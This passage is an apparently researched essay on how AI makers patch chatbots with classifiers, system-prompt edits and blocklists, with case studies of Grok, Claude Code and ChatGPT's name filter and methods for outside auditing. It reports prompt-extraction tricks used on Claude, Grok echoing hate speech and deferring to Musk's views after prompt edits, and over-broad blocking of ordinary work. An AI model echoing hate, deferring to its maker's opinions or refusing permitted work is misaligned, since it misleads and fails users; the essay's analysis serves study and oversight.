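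*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any possible text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rule. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, someone could list and correct them, and the corrected filter would be such an algorithm.

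Software can enforce a list of blocked names exactly, because it can always check whether a name appears. ChatGPT's filter for Brian Hood could enforce its rule perfectly and still fail, because the rule didn't match the harm. Rules about what a text means or what a program will do match the harm better, but software may be unable to enforce them exactly.

None of this sets a minimum on how often a filter errs in ordinary use. A filter could make infinitely many mistakes across all possible texts and still err on only one in a billion actual requests. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce something. They also warn that extra blocking isn't automatically safe, since it can withhold a warning or a remedy. In cybersecurity, for example, the classifier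 may stop someone who is trying to fix a vulnerability.

### Error rates before and after an update

If no filter is perfect, a developer has to decide how good one must be before releasing a model. In June, Anthropic made up for an imprecise biology classifier by making it very broad. In November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic has relied heavily on classifiers, so the pause suggests that tightening them can't always keep up with the models. It is unclear from the statement whether the classifiers were missing too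 much or blocking too much, or what standard they have to meet.

The maker could answer much of this by publishing error rates for each update. It would run the old and new classifiers on the same two sets of requests. One set would contain harmful requests, including variations on the reported technique written by people who had not seen the training data. The other would be a random sample of real traffic, with extra samples from coding and biology so that the average didn't hide errors in those fields. Reviewers would judge the blocked requests without knowing which version had blocked them, and would count those in the safety margin separately.

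The sample of real traffic has to be large. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that sample would contain about five false alarms, too few to detect a rise to 0.12%. A company with millions of users can easily collect enough traffic, especially if it runs the new version in the background before release, as Cisco does, but an outside tester's 120 questions are too few. Publishing the overall miss rate would give attackers little help, since it doesn't reveal which requests get through.

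The June classifier would be a good example of a narrow patch if it blocked nearly all altered versions of Amazon's technique with only a few more false alarms per million coding requests. If false alarms rose several times over and the altered versions still got through, Anthropic would have blocked a large amount of ordinary programming to stop one reported method. For biology, if the miss rate stayed level while fallbacks fell by 85%, most of the blocking at launch was unnecessary.

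## Editing the system prompt: does one sentence do only what was meant?

A system prompt edit is quick to make and can cover cases nobody listed, but the developer can't fully control how the model applies it.

### An instruction the model interprets

Software enforces a blocklist entry, but it only passes a system-prompt line to the model with the rest of the prompt and the conversation. The model computes each new word from all of that text together. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Instruction Bleed* that nothing in this computation confines a line to its own section. The model processes a heading such as "Persona" as more text, even though it looks like a boundary to the person writing the prompt. The model may therefore ignore a line, apply it where it doesn't belong, or respond to it differently depending on what else is in the prompt.

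*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-4o ignored its instructions while helping young adults think about their careers. Two groups of users talked to the model, each under a different prompt. Only the second prompt asked for "gently challenging" questions, but the model challenged users in about 1% of its turns under both. The second prompt also told the model not to validate everything automatically. It still praised or reassured users in 52% of its turns, down from 84% under the first prompt's milder instruction, and some of that drop may come from differences between the groups.

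The model did much better with a limit of two sentences per reply, which it followed in 72% of turns, though compliance fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. Nepal and colleagues therefore advise developers to write rules that someone can check by counting. But a model can still break such rules. When one prompt told the model to ask a single question at a time, about 40% of its turns contained several.

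OpenAI's emergency edit of April 2025 also instructed the same model to avoid flattery, but in a different product. The career study suggests that such an instruction may reduce flattery but not come close to ending it.

Lin and Liu tested whether lines in a prompt affect each other, using an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scores how well a CV matches a job on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a job category irrelevant to the jobs tested to a shared rules file raised the average score by 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). No hiring recommendation changed, so a test of recommendations alone would have missed the shift. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes had no detectable effect. The job category went into a table that the assistant uses when scoring, so the experiment is better evidence that related lines interfere with each other than that any edit can affect any behavior.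 It covered only one system and twelve job descriptions.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers in *Prompt Governance?* and found contradictory claims about whether system prompts make models safer, more accurate or more consistent. They warn that relying on prompt text can create a "false sense of control".

### Grok's prompt edits, February to July 2025

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation. The company removed the line after users pointed it out.

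Grok still named Musk while the instruction was in place. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok revealed the instruction and called Musk "a notable contender" for the title of biggest disinformation spreader, citing his reach and influence. After the instruction was removed, Grok named him without hedging. The instruction seems to have softened the answer without preventing it, perhaps because it only covered sources and the model could reach a similar conclusion without them.

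The next edit had far too broad an effect. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI changed the prompt to direct Grok, in the company's later words, "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes its reply to a user who had asked about a baseball pitcher's pay. The reply didn't mention baseball, but called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described the narrative as "imagined". The edit made Grok raise the topic almost everywhere, but did not make it endorse the claim consistently.

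xAI said that the employee had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks and began publishing its prompts. In July a congressional task force was still asking what those checks were, in a letter released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

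Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new lines. A separate software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back a set of old instructions. These were live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then took the bot offline.

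xAI looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the answers changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that together they had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hate speech already in a thread.

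A reviewer could easily have approved the line about tone, because it is sensible advice for answering a joke or a condolence message. It becomes dangerous when the model is replying in a thread full of extremists. Reading a prompt line carefully is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the kinds of posts the model will answer.

xAI removed the old instructions and restructured the system. Its diagnosis is plausible, but the company published no results from the ablations, and Willison could not find the line about political correctness in the prompt history it had made public. The lines added over the holiday weekend may have contributed too. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond.

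xAI had blamed the July 8 posts on the prompt and not on the underlying model. Grok 4, released the next day, had two faults that did come from the model's behaviour. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. Asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often searched X for Musk's. The Decoder found no line in the prompt telling it to consult Musk. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for its maker's.

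xAI responded by adding more lines to the prompt. One, published on July 15 and quoted by Willison (2025), required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI instructed the model not to search when asked about its identity, behaviour or preferences, on the grounds that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". xAI later added "even when asked". If Grok follows this line literally, it will also not look up what it posted on July 8, although outside reports are the best source for that.

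For the habit of consulting Musk, xAI treated its prompt edits as a stopgap while it worked on the model itself.

### Forty-one political questions under successive prompts

Most accounts of these edits rely on screenshots, which people tend to share when an answer is shocking. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a more systematic test by the newspaper. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions through Grok's API with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, to recreate older versions of the public chatbot.

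One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

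The edits changed the politics of Grok's answers substantially, but a sizeable minority of the answers moved to the left. This was presumably unintended, since Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke". A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without the editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions, which also suggests that the prompt had a large effect.

The test correctly attributes the changes in Grok's answers to the prompts only if the model behind the API stayed the same. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, since Grok doesn't give the same answer every time, but the study examined thousands of answers (WUSF, 2025), which should have averaged much of this out. The larger weakness is that xAI never stated how it wanted each of the 41 answers to change, so nobody can count how many of the changes were side effects.

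### The length limit in Claude Code

The best-documented case of a prompt line with a side effect involved a fix for wordiness, which is measurable, rather than for harmful output. In April 2026, Anthropic edited the prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, because the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote too much. Among other remedies, Anthropic added a line limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail.

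According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line did not lower the score on any evaluation the company ran during several weeks of internal testing, and it shipped with the new model on April 16. Users were already complaining about Claude Code's quality, partly because of two earlier changes unrelated to the prompt. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

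The company had known that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it "smarter on hard problems". The exception for tasks that need more detail covered only the final response, not the text between tool calls. Some of what the limit on that text removed may have been helping the model work through the task.

Brevity can also improve answers. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that a similar instruction raised large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. However, the experiment used only problems on which large models had done worse than small ones, so it favoured any change that stopped large models from rambling. On a reading comprehension test, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

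In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of adding instructions on a model's ability to solve problems. They took problems that a model had already solved and gave them back to it with five added instructions, each describing a feature of its successful answer, such as its length, style or method. The model therefore only had to do what it had done before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91% of the problems again, and the other 20 models did worse.

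Part of that loss is ordinary variation, because a model may fail a problem on the second attempt even if nothing has changed. When Qi and colleagues only reworded maths problems to make them longer, six of the models solved 93% to 98% of them again. With the added instructions, the same models solved 87% to 91%. Instructions that asked for nothing new therefore seem to have reduced the share of problems these models solved again by three to eight percentage points. The instructions were part of the user's request, so a line in a system prompt may have a different effect.

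The effect also depends on the model. *One Battle After Another* (2025) reports that removing a system prompt made Gemini 3 Pro considerably worse at following instructions over a long conversation and Llama 4 slightly better. This is a reason not to put a line written for one model in every model's system prompt, as Anthropic had done with the length limit.

### Anthropic's new controls

After the incident Anthropic announced tighter controls on Claude Code's system prompt:

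- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the prompt.
- It will keep using ablation to measure the effect of each line.
- It has told its developers to restrict a line written for one model to that model, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a waiting period, further evaluations and a gradual rollout.

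The broader evaluations would probably have caught the April fault before release, since they caught it afterwards. Restricting the line to Opus 4.7 would have spared people using the older models, and a gradual rollout would have exposed fewer users during the four days.

These controls resemble regression testing, in which programmers rerun a set of tests after every change to check that nothing has stopped working. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends similar practices for prompts, including a record of why each line changed and trials that compare the old and new versions on live users.

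Testing a prompt is harder than testing ordinary code, because a model may fail a test today that it passed yesterday. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) treats what should count as a regression in such a system as an open problem. An answer that differs from the old one isn't necessarily worse, and a single failure may be chance.

Small effects take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks and a new prompt line reduces this to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3,800 independent attempts with each prompt. Running both prompts on the same tasks can reduce that number, but a few hundred attempts could easily miss the drop.

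An average can also hide a large drop on some tasks. A three-point drop overall might be a 15-point drop on one-fifth of the tasks and no change on the rest. *CASPER* (2026) therefore tests language models on "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. For Claude Code, one slice might be long debugging sessions and another short questions about syntax.

Ablation has a blind spot of its own when two lines can each cause the same fault. In this invented example, a chatbot has one line about matching a post's tone and another about being engaging:

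| Lines in the prompt | Replies that echo hate speech |
|---|---|
| Both | 10% |
| Tone line only | 9% |
| Engagement line only | 9% |
| Neither | 0% |

Removing either line alone barely helps, so a developer who tests one line at a time might conclude that both are harmless. Testing pairs would reveal the problem, but a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs. The results also go out of date whenever someone adds a line or changes the model.

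### Unpredictable, or badly tested?

The Grok incidents are better evidence about xAI's controls than about how predictable prompt edits can be with careful testing. Ordinary code handled the same way would cause outages too. Nobody at xAI appears to have tested the February and May edits properly, since in both cases an employee bypassed the usual approval, and the July instructions came back by accident.

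The Claude Code case is a fairer test, and it partly supports both readings. Anthropic tested the line for weeks and still missed the fault, which suggests that developers can't easily predict where a side effect will appear. But a wider set of tests did reveal the fault and the line responsible, which led to a quick repair. On this evidence, prompt edits are manageable when the developer already knows how to measure the side effect. Coding tasks are a favourable case because software can often check the result, while flattery and political slant are harder to grade.

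A developer could learn more from testing an edit by first writing down which answers should change and which should not. It would then run the old prompt, the new prompt and a third version that rewords an existing line without changing its meaning. The third version matters because almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers. Graders who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer would compare all three on the original fault, on closely related topics and on unrelated work.

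If the unexpected changes over 50 or so edits were rarely larger than those from rewording alone, and tests caught most of the exceptions before release, developers would have good reason to treat prompts like code. If large side effects kept appearing on unexpected topics, or users kept finding them first, prompt edits would be too unpredictable to rely on for serious harms. Anthropic's new controls should already be producing some of this evidence. It could most usefully publish how many prompt changes its tests have stopped and how many faults have still reached users.

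## Do patches pile up?

A chatbot that has been in service for several years may be running dozens of patches, and its maker has to test each new one alongside the old ones. Patch debt is the growing effort needed to keep, test and work around patches that nobody has removed.

Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992 to describe the long-term cost of building software quickly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied it to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They accept that a shortcut can be worth taking if the team cleans up afterwards, but they worry that teams put off the cleanup while the costs compound unnoticed.

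Sculley and colleagues describe a "correction cascade" that closely resembles the patching of chatbots. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. The second model then depends on the first one's particular mistakes. If the team keeps adding corrections to corrections, it can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend teaching the original model the corrections directly, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

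Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and its maker adds a line to the system prompt telling it to be blunt. The blunt answers upset people in distress, so the maker adds a line telling it to treat them gently, then tightens a classifier to catch the harsh answers that still get through. The next version of the model doesn't flatter users, so the instruction to be blunt may now make it rude, but the maker can't safely delete that instruction without rechecking the other two patches.

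### How a patch outlives its reason

In the Tarrick example, an employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to say that the bookkeeper has a criminal record. Two years later the employee works elsewhere and nobody is responsible for the line. Nobody remembers which answers prompted it, or whether anyone tested it. The company has replaced the model twice, and the current one may never have made the accusation.

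Someone who deletes the line gains very little, because the prompt only gets one sentence shorter. If the accusation comes back, they have to explain why they removed the protection. Keeping the line may make the chatbot slightly worse for everyone, but nobody is likely to be blamed for it.

Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls this problem in prompts "prompt debt". It includes prompts without owners or tests, phrases whose purpose everyone has forgotten, and wording that suits only one version of a model. Prompts need documentation, which is easy to overlook because they are in plain English. For example, Willison quotes the line "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" from the instructions for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A newcomer reading that line would have no idea why somebody wrote it.

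Dingler also offers an economic explanation. Programmers can rerun the tests for ordinary code at almost no cost, but every test of a prompt requires paid calls to a model. Adding a line and trying it on a few examples costs very little, but checking whether a line can be deleted costs much more. If a maker has 500 test questions, samples five answers to each and needs three model calls per answer, checking one line takes 7,500 calls, and checking 40 lines one at a time takes 300,000.

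A line deleted from the live prompt can return in a later update if the old text stays in the company's software, as happened with the instructions behind Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. In a similar case described by Sculley and colleagues, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### The arithmetic of a crowded prompt

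Small failure rates add up quickly. If a model follows each of 100 instructions 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them in one answer is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The result depends heavily on how reliable the model is on each instruction:

| Chance of following each instruction | All of 10 | All of 40 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
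| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |

This overstates the problem for most real prompts, because few conversations involve every instruction. If only five of the 100 instructions matter to a conversation, a model that follows each one 99% of the time will follow all five about 95% of the time.

Patches can also interfere with each other. Forty patches make 780 pairs, and a forty-first adds 40 more. If one pair in a hundred interferes, a developer with 40 patches has about eight conflicts to find. Some faults may involve more than two patches. Anthropic says that a length limit in Claude Code's prompt hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but does not say which ones.

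### Experiments with many instructions

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (July 2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. Even the best models included only 68% of the words when given all 500, and models tended to favour instructions near the start.

That limit is already out of date. When the software company Arize repeated the test in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, 2026), current models still included every word when given 500. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, though it acknowledges that including a word is only a stand-in for other kinds of instruction. Including words is probably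 an easy task, since a model can work through the list one by one.

Models do much worse when the rules constrain the whole answer. Eliav (*Prompt Design at Scale*, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Most of the rules required or banned particular words, but five set features such as length, number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, it never followed them all in 160 attempts.

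These results are worse than they would be if failures on different rules were independent. In that case, Sonnet 5's 24% success rate with 40 rules would mean that it followed each rule about 96.5% of the time, and it should have got about 6% of the 80-rule essays completely right, or nine or ten out of 160. It got none, so its reliability on each rule probably fell as the list grew.

Two experiments from August 2026 gave conflicting results on whether instructions interfere with each other. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints and found that failures were nearly independent. The constraints were difficult, such as writing an essay without a particular letter. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying eight 41% chances together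 gives less than 0.1%, but the actual rate was higher because the averages combine very different models, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) found more interference. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, and in doing so broke four of the seven other instructions, including one to write everything in lower case. Of the 231 pairs of instructions the paper tested, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the rest failed together significantly more often than expected from their separate failure rates. That share is uncertain, because the reported confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% doesn't include the paper's own estimate.

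The different ways of choosing instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Vasileva's software rejected combinations of instructions that could not all be followed at once, including about 98% of combinations with 12 constraints. Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random because, they argued, nobody screens real prompts for conflicts. A prompt that several teams have patched over several years is probably more like their random combinations. But their instructions all governed the form of the same answer, whereas a line about Tarrick and a line about eating disorders would rarely apply to the same answer.

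Many prompt patches are prohibitions, which may also hold up better than other instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys earlier experiments. In one, a second, demanding task made models worse at following rules about the form of their answers but hardly affected how well they followed prohibitions. In another test, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions taken from real AI agents.

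### Debt in public code

Programmers often admit in code comments that something needs fixing. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, looked for such comments in about 93,000 Python files that used language models, collected by January 2024. In a sample of 998 of these comments, 66 concerned prompts, more than any other problem specific to language models. A typical one was "TODO: refine the prompt template".

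*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) tracked comments admitting technical debt in 159 projects. Programmers eventually removed 49% of them, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file, so the oldest shortcuts mostly stayed. However, the detection software was unreliable. When the researchers checked 377 comments by hand, 44% were not admissions of debt. Programmers can also only admit to problems they know about, so Dingler expects most prompt debt to go unnoticed until it causes an incident.

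Instruction files for coding assistants provide more direct evidence. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, which found that they change mainly through frequent small additions. It also cites an experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran the same model under 35 successive releases of the software around it. The text processed per task rose by more than 70%, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. But one study cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that most rule files for the code editor Cursor never changed after creation. The same paper reports Chakrabarti's finding that recording the reason for an instruction makes it easier to remove later.

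### What Anthropic has deleted

Developers can delete old system-prompt instructions when they release a new model, and Anthropic has done so several times. In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) compared the prompt for Claude 4 with the one for Claude 3.7, which a user had persuaded the model to reveal. The older prompt contained "hot-fixes", such as instructions to count letters step by step and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems, all of which were gone from the new one. When Breunig asked Claude 4 how many Rs are in "strawberry", a question that earlier models used to get wrong, it answered correctly without the old instruction.

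Breunig infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to avoid these mistakes. This is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it, and one question is a small test. The new prompt also added a hot-fix telling Claude not to open its answers by praising the user's question. Breunig links it to the GPT-4o sycophancy incident a month earlier, which came too late for Anthropic to train against. Even after the deletions, the prompt was about 23,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

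The same thing happened a year later. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a reminder of who was president, which the newer model already knew, and an instruction to avoid words such as "genuinely". Anthropic also greatly expanded the child safety section and added guidance on eating disorders.

The deletions that Breunig and Willison describe mostly concern style, simple mistakes and outdated facts. A company can try removing such lines at little risk, because the worst outcome is an overused word or a miscounted letter. Removing the guidance on eating disorders would require much stronger evidence that the model no longer needed it. Lines added in response to serious harm may therefore accumulate even if the company deletes the others with every release.

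The largest reported reduction is in Claude Code's system prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that Anthropic removed 26 lines and added 7 in September 2025, leaving 169. In a July 2026 interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar discussed a cut of 80%. Shihipar said that the old prompt had been "over-constraining" the newest models. The team removed examples because the models came up with better ideas without them, and cut back on "do not do this" instructions because these could confuse Claude when a user asked for something different.

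Wu said some of the old instructions were correct about 90% of the time. One told the model to always verify changes to a page's appearance, even when a user only wanted a quick wording change. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a passage Willison quotes, it reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests.

This complicates Arize's conclusion that long prompts are now safe. A strong model is more likely than a weak one to follow an outdated instruction, even when doing so causes harm. Removing bad rules therefore still helps even a model that can keep track of 2,000 rules.

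The 80% cut shows that a maker can remove a large amount of accumulated prompt text at once. But much of what the team removed was general guidance and examples rather than patches for harmful behaviour, and Anthropic has published no test results for the shorter prompt. The cut applies only to the newest models. Older ones keep the full prompt, so Anthropic now maintains several prompts and may need to test a patch meant for every model with each of them.

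### Finding the lines that can go

Model releases don't come with a list of the patches they have made unnecessary. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding assistants, recommends recording which model each rule was written for and setting a date to test it again. When a new model arrives, the maker would switch the rule off and repeat the task that originally went wrong. Some old faults return. In one such replay, a newer model made the original mistake in all three attempts.

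*Cortex* (2026) describes software that automates this kind of check. Its developers had built up a set of rules that raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by about 67 percentage points on the relevant tasks. The same rules added only about 6 points for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which succeeded 89% of the time without them. The software classified two of the four rules it examined as removable. But when the developers planted four useless items as a test, it gave the expected result for only two. A maker could use such a tool to suggest deletions, but shouldn't let it delete safety instructions unsupervised.

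A maker can also tidy a prompt without removing any of its requirements. Anand and Chattaraj had a model group related instructions, merge duplicates and state which instruction takes priority when two conflict. With the reorganized prompt, the share of instructions GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, but there was no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models they tested.

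### Blocklists and classifiers

A case from image recognition suggests that companies don't always remove a block when their models improve. In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, labelled a photo of two Black people as gorillas. Google blocked the app from using the label, which was still missing years later. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's article about ChatGPT's blocked names wrote that Google had admitted it had found no correct solution, but the comment is weak evidence of Google's reasons.

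A newer model that made this mistake only once in ten million photos of people would still make it about a hundred times in a billion, and a single screenshot could cause another scandal. Lifting the block would let people search for their pictures from the zoo. Keeping it is probably right, even though it has become permanent without ever fixing the fault.

Unlike instructions in a prompt, blocklist entries don't interfere with each other, and software can check 10,000 strings as reliably as ten. Longer lists still do more harm to other users, because each entry can also block harmless answers. If each entry blocks one in a million harmless answers, 1,000 entries block about one in a thousand.

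Outdated blocklist entries are also harder to notice, because the block hides whether the model would still make the false claim. Five names still triggered ChatGPT's filter about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI may have confirmed that GPT-4o still made false claims about all five people, but it has never said so.

Classifiers fall between prompts and blocklists in how much they pile up. Each additional classifier adds false positives, so five that each wrongly block 0.1% of requests could together wrongly block up to 0.5%. Retraining may not remove old rules, since the maker may keep the examples behind them, as Sangfor does. However, a maker can rewrite a classifier's rules. Anthropic loosened two of the classifier rules for Fable 5 within about three months of imposing them.

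Users are also less likely to question a block that comes without an explanation, as ChatGPT's did. Prompt lines at least come up for review when a maker prepares a new model, because the model may behave differently with the old text. A blocklist works the same way with any model, so a new release gives the maker no particular reason to review it.

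## Can outsiders see and check a patch?

Users found ChatGPT's name filter by accident, and people who wanted to read its system prompt had to trick the model into revealing it. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the company who checks its work, needs more than lucky finds. They need to know that a patch exists, what triggers it, why the maker added it, when it last changed and what it blocks by mistake. How much of this they can learn without the maker's help depends on the type of patch:

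| What an auditor needs to know | System prompt edit | String blocklist | Classifier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Easy if the maker publishes the prompt | Only by hitting a listed string | Easy if the software announces its blocks |
| What triggers it | The wording is readable, but the model may apply it unpredictably | Clear once someone has found the string | Only roughly, by trying many requests |
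| Why the maker added it | Usually a guess | Usually a guess | Known if the maker announces it |
| When it changed | Easy if the maker keeps dated versions | Only by repeated probing | Only by repeated testing or an announcement |
| What it blocks by mistake | By comparing answers with and without the line | Roughly, from how common the name is | Only the maker has enough real traffic |

### Reading prompts and guessing names

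Anyone can compare two published prompts line by line. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes software that checks once a day the prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps and records every change. The prompt for Fable 5.1 had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, including lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. That wording suggests a possible false positive, since some of the people who say this will be songwriters. Willison also tested an example from the prompt by asking Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog. The model declined to draw Sonic, using almost the same words as the prompt's sample reply.

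Anthropic doesn't explain in its published text why it added the section. Willison suspects the change is connected to a lawsuit that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell brought over lyrics, which made the news within days of the change.

A published prompt can also be incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and withholds the versions it uses in other chats. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer included the rules for ending abusive conversations. But when Willison asked the model about them, its answer described such rules in detail and attributed them to a separate block of text. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but a rule removed from the published prompt may still be in effect elsewhere in the model's instructions.

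Outsiders can't read a blocklist, so they find an entry only when someone types a listed name, as ChatGPT's users did. Random testing would probably miss every entry. If a developer has blocked 20 names out of 10 million, an auditor who tries 100,000 of them at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one blocked name.

Informed guesses work better, but they can also miss blocked names. The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by two of the blocked professors, so Ars Technica tried other authors cited there and found no further blocks. An auditor who tried only the names of people known to have complained would have missed Zittrain. An auditor can confirm by probing that a name is blocked but can't rule out others.

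### A classifier that changes under the same model name

A maker can replace a classifier on its servers without renaming the model behind it. Fable 5 had two classifier updates in the summer of 2026, so a customer who sent it the same request in June, July and late August could have had different results.

Such a change can also affect test scores. In the system card Anthropic published at launch, Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, compared with 88% for the less restricted Mythos 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5's score therefore depends partly on which classifiers were running during the test. Someone who repeated the test in July might have got a lower score from an unchanged model.

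An auditor can detect such changes by sending the same set of requests every week. A few hundred borderline requests are probably more useful than thousands of random ones, because borderline verdicts are the most likely to change when a rule is added. The maker could make this testing unnecessary by attaching version numbers for the prompt, the blocklist and the classifiers to each answer. Outsiders would then know when a patch had changed, even if they couldn't see what was in it.

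### Sending the same request to the app and the API

Researchers often test models through the API, where software can send thousands of requests. They can therefore miss a patch that exists only in the consumer app, such as ChatGPT's name filter or an edit to the Claude apps' system prompt.

The remedy is to send the same request to both. An auditor who suspects a block on Owen Tarrick, the invented bookkeeper, could proceed as follows:

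1. Write 20 questions about Tarrick, some with his name and some that identify him only by his job and city. Add 20 similar questions about someone whom the maker has no reason to block.
2. Send each question several times to the app and to the API on the same day, always in a new conversation, with web search and memory turned off where possible.
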